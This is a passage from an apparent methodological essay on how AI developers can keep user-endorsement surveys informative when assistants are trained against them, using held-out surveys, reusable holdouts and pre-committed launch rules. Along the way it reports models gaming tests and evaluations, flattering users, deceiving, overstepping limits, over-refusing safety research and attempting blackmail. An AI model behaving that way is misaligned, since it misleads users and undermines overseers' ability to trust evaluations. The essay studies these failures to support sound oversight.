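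That prediction may be right if the new version explains things better. But suppose the new version only ends each session by telling users how much they have learned, and the extra 20% still endorse their reliance at 50. The true effect is then zero. Yet among users who say they learned something, average endorsement is 70 with the old version and 63 with the new one, so endorsement in this group now depends on which version they used.

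Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which clicks predict purchases for informative advertisements but not for clickbait. Adding a second early measure, such as time spent on the website, usually reduces the error. A company could also measure whether an assistant's users can later solve a problem without help, which is harder to raise with praise. But no choice of early measures is guaranteed to work. Athey and colleagues prove that the core assumptions can't be tested from the data without long-term outcomes from the new experiment, so the company would find out whether they hold only when the surveys came back.

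### When early signals are good enough

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) proves that, if its assumptions hold, the policy that scores best on the surrogate index is also the best for the long-term outcome. The assumptions can be weaker when choosing between two options, because the index only has to get the direction of the effect right.

Early signals usually get the direction right in ordinary product experiments. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought long-term results rarely reversed early ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. By that standard, a company could often make a launch decision without waiting three months.

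The exceptions matter more for assistants, because some involve things that are appealing but of poor quality. Facebook reduced its filtering of clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. They were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had risen above a comparison group's after three months. Flattery could follow the same pattern, although these companies measured activity, not endorsement.

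Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can occur even when a change affects the long-term outcome only through short-term outcomes. For instance, people with more free time might chat more this week and also keep using the assistant for longer, which would make extra chatting look more valuable than it is.

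An early signal that reliably predicts a later outcome can stop predicting it once a team targets the signal. One of Sigerson and colleagues' participants described a team that finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, and then sends users a notification every 7 days. Past experiments didn't include these notifications, so they can't show how the notifications affect engagement after 60 days.

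### A fast predictor under reinforcement learning

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured what happens when reinforcement learning trains a model against fast predictions of slow results. Their model learned to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing a proposal properly requires a full training run, so they gave another model, GPT-6-sol, 100 real results and used its predictions of how much each new proposal would help as the reward.

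After 16 training steps, this predictor put pairs of proposals for new tasks in the right order 72% of the time. After 128 steps, its accuracy was only 37%, which is worse than chance. In one case, it had predicted a gain from an optimizer change that made the trained model worse. Among proposals for that family of models, the share that used the change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64.

Fresh results largely prevented this. In another run, Lin and colleagues stopped four times to test proposals that the predictor rated highly, and added the real results to its input. The predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. Testing the same number of randomly chosen proposals instead of highly rated ones produced about 36% less improvement on the main group of tasks by step 96. Mistakes about highly rated proposals do the most damage because training is about to reinforce those proposals.

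This is the best evidence that an endorsement predictor could lose its value during training, and that late answers could keep it useful. The remedy would be harder to apply to endorsement. Fresh surveys would still contain users' own bias, and a company can't check one highly rated answer by asking how someone feels about three months of conversations. It would have to give a group of users an assistant that consistently answers that way, then wait before surveying them.

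Waiting for users' later answers would take up most of the training schedule. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant on a proxy reward model, has a stronger model grade it every 50 to 100 steps, and stops once those grades start to fall. If a company used a three-month survey to decide when to stop, checking a 1,000-step run every 100 steps would take two and a half years.

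## Keeping a measure that still informs

A team can use its endorsement survey to make launch decisions, and even for some training, if it keeps a separate measure that nobody optimizes. It should set up the separate measure early, because it can't undo the effects of decisions it has already based on a score.

### Step one: list every use of the score

The list should cover every place where endorsement, or anything like it, already affects training, selection or launches. Thumbs-up ratings and predicted endorsement belong on it because their biases are probably correlated with the survey's. It should also include filters for training data, system prompts chosen by A/B test, launch rules and staff bonuses. OpenAI often tests many minor training adjustments independently and combines them into one ChatGPT update. A company that works this way needs to list those small tests as well as the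 final launch decision.

A measure can also enter training by accident. Anthropic says in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that it avoids training on the reasoning its models write before answering, because doing so could make its safety evaluations less reliable. But a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to this reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, and the same error affected two earlier models. An endorsement survey could leak into training in a similar way if users discuss the questionnaire with the assistant and the company later trains on those conversations.

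### Step two: reserve a second measure

The held-out measure should track benefit, as the main survey does, but share as few of the survey's weaknesses as possible, so it needs its own questions, sample and staff.

New questions are most useful if they have different flaws from the old ones. An overall rating may depend on a few vivid exchanges, so the held-out survey could show people five of their own conversations, picked at random, and ask whether they would rely on the assistant in the same way again. The sample should include people who have stopped using the assistant, but nobody who has taken the main survey.

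Staff who don't work on the assistant should run the held-out survey and keep its questions from those who do. In Gallego's experiments, models wrote special code for a held-out test merely because their instructions described it. The company should therefore also keep the questionnaire out of its training data. Anthropic keeps public test sets out of its training data with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that mark documents for exclusion.

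Outsiders can do part of this work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week pilot in which staff from Transluce, a research organisation, work on site at OpenAI, assess its internal alignment evaluations, and share their conclusions with the company and the public.

Whenever someone sees a held-out result, the team should record the date, the result, the decision it influenced, and what the team would have done otherwise. Without this record, nobody will know in two years whether the measure is still held out.

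Anthropic doesn't train directly on its safety monitors or audits. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple, fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to try out repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a third source. For endorsement, the held-out survey could take the place of the audits, and a fixed set of conversations graded by experts could be the test.

### Step three: decide how many people to ask

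The number of respondents depends on the smallest change the team needs to detect. Suppose it compares two groups of n people whose answers have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

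n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

The earlier examples assumed a standard deviation of 20 points, but 25 is a safer guess for a new questionnaire. Detecting a 1-point change then takes 2 × 625 × 7.85, or about 9,800 respondents per group. The table also shows how many people the company would have to invite if one in five replied.

| Smallest change to detect | Respondents per group | Invitations per group |
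|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 12,300 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 196,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many respondents. Testing whether scores on two surveys rose by different amounts takes twice as many people per group as testing whether scores on one of them rose, because four averages contribute error instead of two. The team can survey fewer people if it also asks them the same questions before they get the new version. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the earlier ones reduces a required sample of 9,800 to about 7,400.

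If the team suspects that flattery shifts its scores by 2 points, it will learn more from a different kind of evidence than from a survey that can detect a half-point change.

### Step four: limit reuse

Surveying new people for every comparison avoids the inflated scores that come from reusing data. But a team building an endorsement predictor would be tempted to reuse data. The team might hold out 10,000 survey responses, test each version of the predictor on them, and keep the versions that score well. Later versions would then fit the quirks of those respondents.

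Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No method can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% accuracy on the held-out set.

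The size of this error follows from the set-up. By luck alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks (10,000 × 2 × 0.159²). Their correlation with the held-out labels averages about 0.015. When they are added together, the sum averages 7.6 units in the direction of the right label, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A normally distributed sum with a mean 0.34 standard deviations above zero gives the right label 63% of the time.

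Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the locked data. The analyst can study the training data freely and ask about the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a predictor's error as a share of the 100-point scale. For each question, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the average on both the training data and the locked data.
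2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the locked average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, it reported the classifier's accuracy correctly to within the threshold of 4 percentage points.

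They also proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true population average until the analyst has asked a set number of questions on which the training data are misleading. The total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the locked sample, but the limit on misleading ones grows slightly more slowly than the square of the sample size, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies as a weakness of the method.

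With the constants in the proof, a survey would need about 69 million respondents for 1,000 questions, 10 of them misleading, at a tolerance of 5 points out of 100 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and 10,000 examples were enough in their experiment.

A simpler result from the same paper suits a small team better. If the team has learned only k yes-or-no answers from the locked data, the chance of a misleading result on the next check is at most 2^k times what it would be with fresh data. After ten answers, the chance could be up to 1,024 times as high. But if at most one of the ten was a failure, only 11 sequences of answers are possible, so the chance is at most 11 times as high. The team should therefore report results on the locked data as pass or fail, not as scores, and run the check only on candidates it expects to pass.

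These guarantees keep the reported average close to the average rating the whole population would give, so they don't protect against bias in the ratings themselves. If the whole population rates a flattering assistant 2 points too high, the training data and the locked data will agree, and Thresholdout will report the inflated score without deducting anything from the budget. The Thresholdout guarantee also assumes that the locked data are independent draws from one fixed population, but an assistant's users change over the years, partly because of the assistant.

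Bias also builds up with each decision, even if each one uses new respondents, so the team could limit itself to one decision per launch and use the held-out survey only to reject candidates. After several launches, it could replace the questions. This would remove any bias that came from the old wording, but not bias from a general fondness for flattery.

### Step five: test for degradation

The first test compares the main survey with the held-out survey at several points in training. Since each survey takes three months, the team should save a few checkpoints and give these and the old version to randomly chosen groups of users at the same time. Suppose the team trains the assistant on a predictor built from the main survey, then surveys 9,800 people per group with each questionnaire. The table shows invented results, measured against the old version.

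| Checkpoint | Main survey | Held-out survey | Held-out gain per point on the main survey since the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2 | +1.5 | 0.75 |
| Middle | +4 | +2 | 0.25 |
| Final | +6 | +2 | 0 |

Some gap between the surveys is normal. In the earlier model of benefit plus unrelated Gaussian bias, the held-out survey rises by a constant fraction of the main survey's gain. If that fraction shrinks as training continues, it indicates degradation. Here the held-out survey rose 1.5 points during the main survey's first 2-point gain, but only 0.5 points during its next 4-point gain. That change is probably too large to be due to chance. If each group had 400 people, chance could easily explain it, because a held-out gain of 2 points would be barely larger than its standard error.

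Two measures can also disagree for reasons unrelated to optimization. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. Mistaken guesses about what the tests were for may therefore explain the gap. People misread questionnaires too, so the team should interview a few respondents before concluding that the assistant has learned to exploit the main survey.

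Optimizing a score doesn't always open a gap between the score and what it is meant to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced these failures on a held-out benchmark and in separate audits that used longer conversations. This is encouraging for rewards based on a model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence about rewards based on user approval.

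The second test uses outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion. The team could check whether code still runs a month later, whether buyers return what the assistant recommended, or how well users solve a problem without help. For relationship advice, the best substitute may be reviewers who read conversations without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to other behaviour, combining fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and adversarial audits because each has limits.

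The main survey has risen by 6 points and the held-out survey by 2, but suppose that the share of users who can solve a problem unaided is the same with the final checkpoint as with the old version. Random assignment rules out a general change in users' mood, and the sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain either rise. At least five explanations remain.

| Explanation | What would help to test it |
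|---|---|
| There is no benefit. Both surveys share a bias worth 2 points, and the main survey has another 4 of its own. | Remove the suspected cause, such as praise at the end of a session, for a random half of users and see whether both scores fall |
| The 2 points are benefit of a kind the outcome test misses, such as time saved. | Measure that kind of benefit directly |
| The 2 points are benefit, but the outcome test was too small or too early to detect it. | Repeat the test later with more people |
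| The held-out questions respond less to the same improvement, so 2 points there may equal 6 on the main survey. | Compare how far the two surveys moved between earlier versions |
| Some users gained and others lost, so the average outcome stayed the same. | Break the results down by topic and type of user |

The fourth explanation fits the final result but not the checkpoints, because a less responsive questionnaire would have lagged from the start. The third depends on the size of the outcome test. If half of all users can solve the problem and 1,000 people per group attempt it, the 95% confidence interval for the change is plus or minus 4.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real improvement of 3 points. With 9,800 people per group, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 1.4 points, and the test would almost certainly detect a 3-point improvement.

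The team should assume the first explanation is right until it has evidence for one of the others. Because training rewarded the assistant for high predicted endorsement, the team has a reason to expect inflated scores, but no comparable reason to expect invisible benefits.

The third test randomizes access to the assistant, as Zhao and colleagues did when they paused some people's use for two weeks. A company comparing two versions could take the assistant away from a random half of each version's users for the same period. Suppose people with access complete 60% of a set of tasks on either version, but without access, users of the old version complete 50% and users of the new version 44%. The new version has left people less able to do the tasks without it, which a survey of satisfied users would probably miss.

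This test is expensive because it compares four groups instead of two. People who agree to give up an assistant may be those who need it least, so the result could understate dependence. The company should exclude anyone who could be harmed by suddenly losing access, which biases the result in the same direction.

### Step six: decide in advance what a failed check triggers

If a team decides what counts as a failure only after seeing the result, it will find reasons to launch. OpenAI had already finished the GPT-4o update when it had to judge its testers' unease about it.

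The rules can be short. For example, the company keeps the old version if the held-out score falls by 1 point or more. It releases an earlier checkpoint if the held-out score rose by less than half a point during the last third of the main survey's rise. If outcomes have not changed at any checkpoint, it keeps the old version until someone has tested the other explanations. The last rule would hold back the version in the example. If the 2 points did reflect a real benefit, users would have to wait some months for it, which is an acceptable delay for a modest improvement.

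OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for something similar at an earlier stage. Under its proposal, developers would have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its draft guidelines also cover how to investigate incidents of misalignment.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticised the practice of fixing a model after it fails a check and then running the same check again. The criticism was a response to Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released version is bound to pass, whether or not the underlying problem has gone. The blogger suggested that developers see the results of some evaluations much less often, ideally only once, at the end. But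 nostalgebraist conceded in the same comment that a developer who fixes the model after seeing those results is again using the test to guide training.

Two of the Anthropic report's co-authors replied. One said the team had not kept any evaluation strictly separate until the end, but had relied more on those it had used less in training. The other said the team had not iterated very hard against its assessment, which included both fixed tests and active searches by staff for bad behaviour. He agreed that repeating such a search until it found nothing would eventually have much the same effect.

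A team has three main options after a failure.

| Option | Main cost | What a later pass is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the candidate and build another from a different training idea | Months of work, and any real improvement the candidate contained | Nearly as much as a first pass |
| Diagnose the cause, then repair it without tuning against the check | Weeks or months of investigation, which may find nothing | A good deal, if the diagnosis is right |
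| Retrain until the check passes | Little | Very little |

Repeated retraining makes a pass nearly worthless for the same reason that training on a launch test can: bad models end up passing too.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, as Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task. Jackson approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The stakes are lower for an endorsement check, but the team whose launch depends on the result should still not be allowed to waive the rule.

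Discarding a failed model removes the most direct route to a false pass, which is to make small changes to that model. It doesn't remove the pressure altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, and any developer that builds a successor knows which tests the last model failed.

Anthropic's risk report gives examples of diagnosing unwanted behaviour. One model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between existing training datasets, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features, and confirmed that those features caused refusals. They then corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so a later test on such requests was still informative. Repairing a tendency to attempt blackmail took several months and used training data very unlike the test. Anthropic chose not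 to correct some other behaviour, including whistleblowing, because it had not investigated the causes thoroughly enough to justify a repair.

That restraint is hard to maintain under a deadline. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of whether the model refused requests that could help someone misuse biology. With the separate safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one benchmark. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant without filters refused every request in that benchmark. Versions with all safeguards on had refused the requests throughout, so the failure was in a second line of defence. The new result could come from a thorough repair or from one that covered only requests like those in the benchmark. New requests,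 written after the repair by people who had not discussed them with the developer, would help to distinguish the two.

An endorsement team can prepare for this by writing two held-out questionnaires at the start and using only one. If a candidate fails, staff can study the first questionnaire's results in detail to find the cause, and from then on use that questionnaire to develop repairs. They then test the repaired version with the second questionnaire, which nobody working on the repair has seen. After each failure, the company has to write another spare questionnaire and wait three months for the new result.
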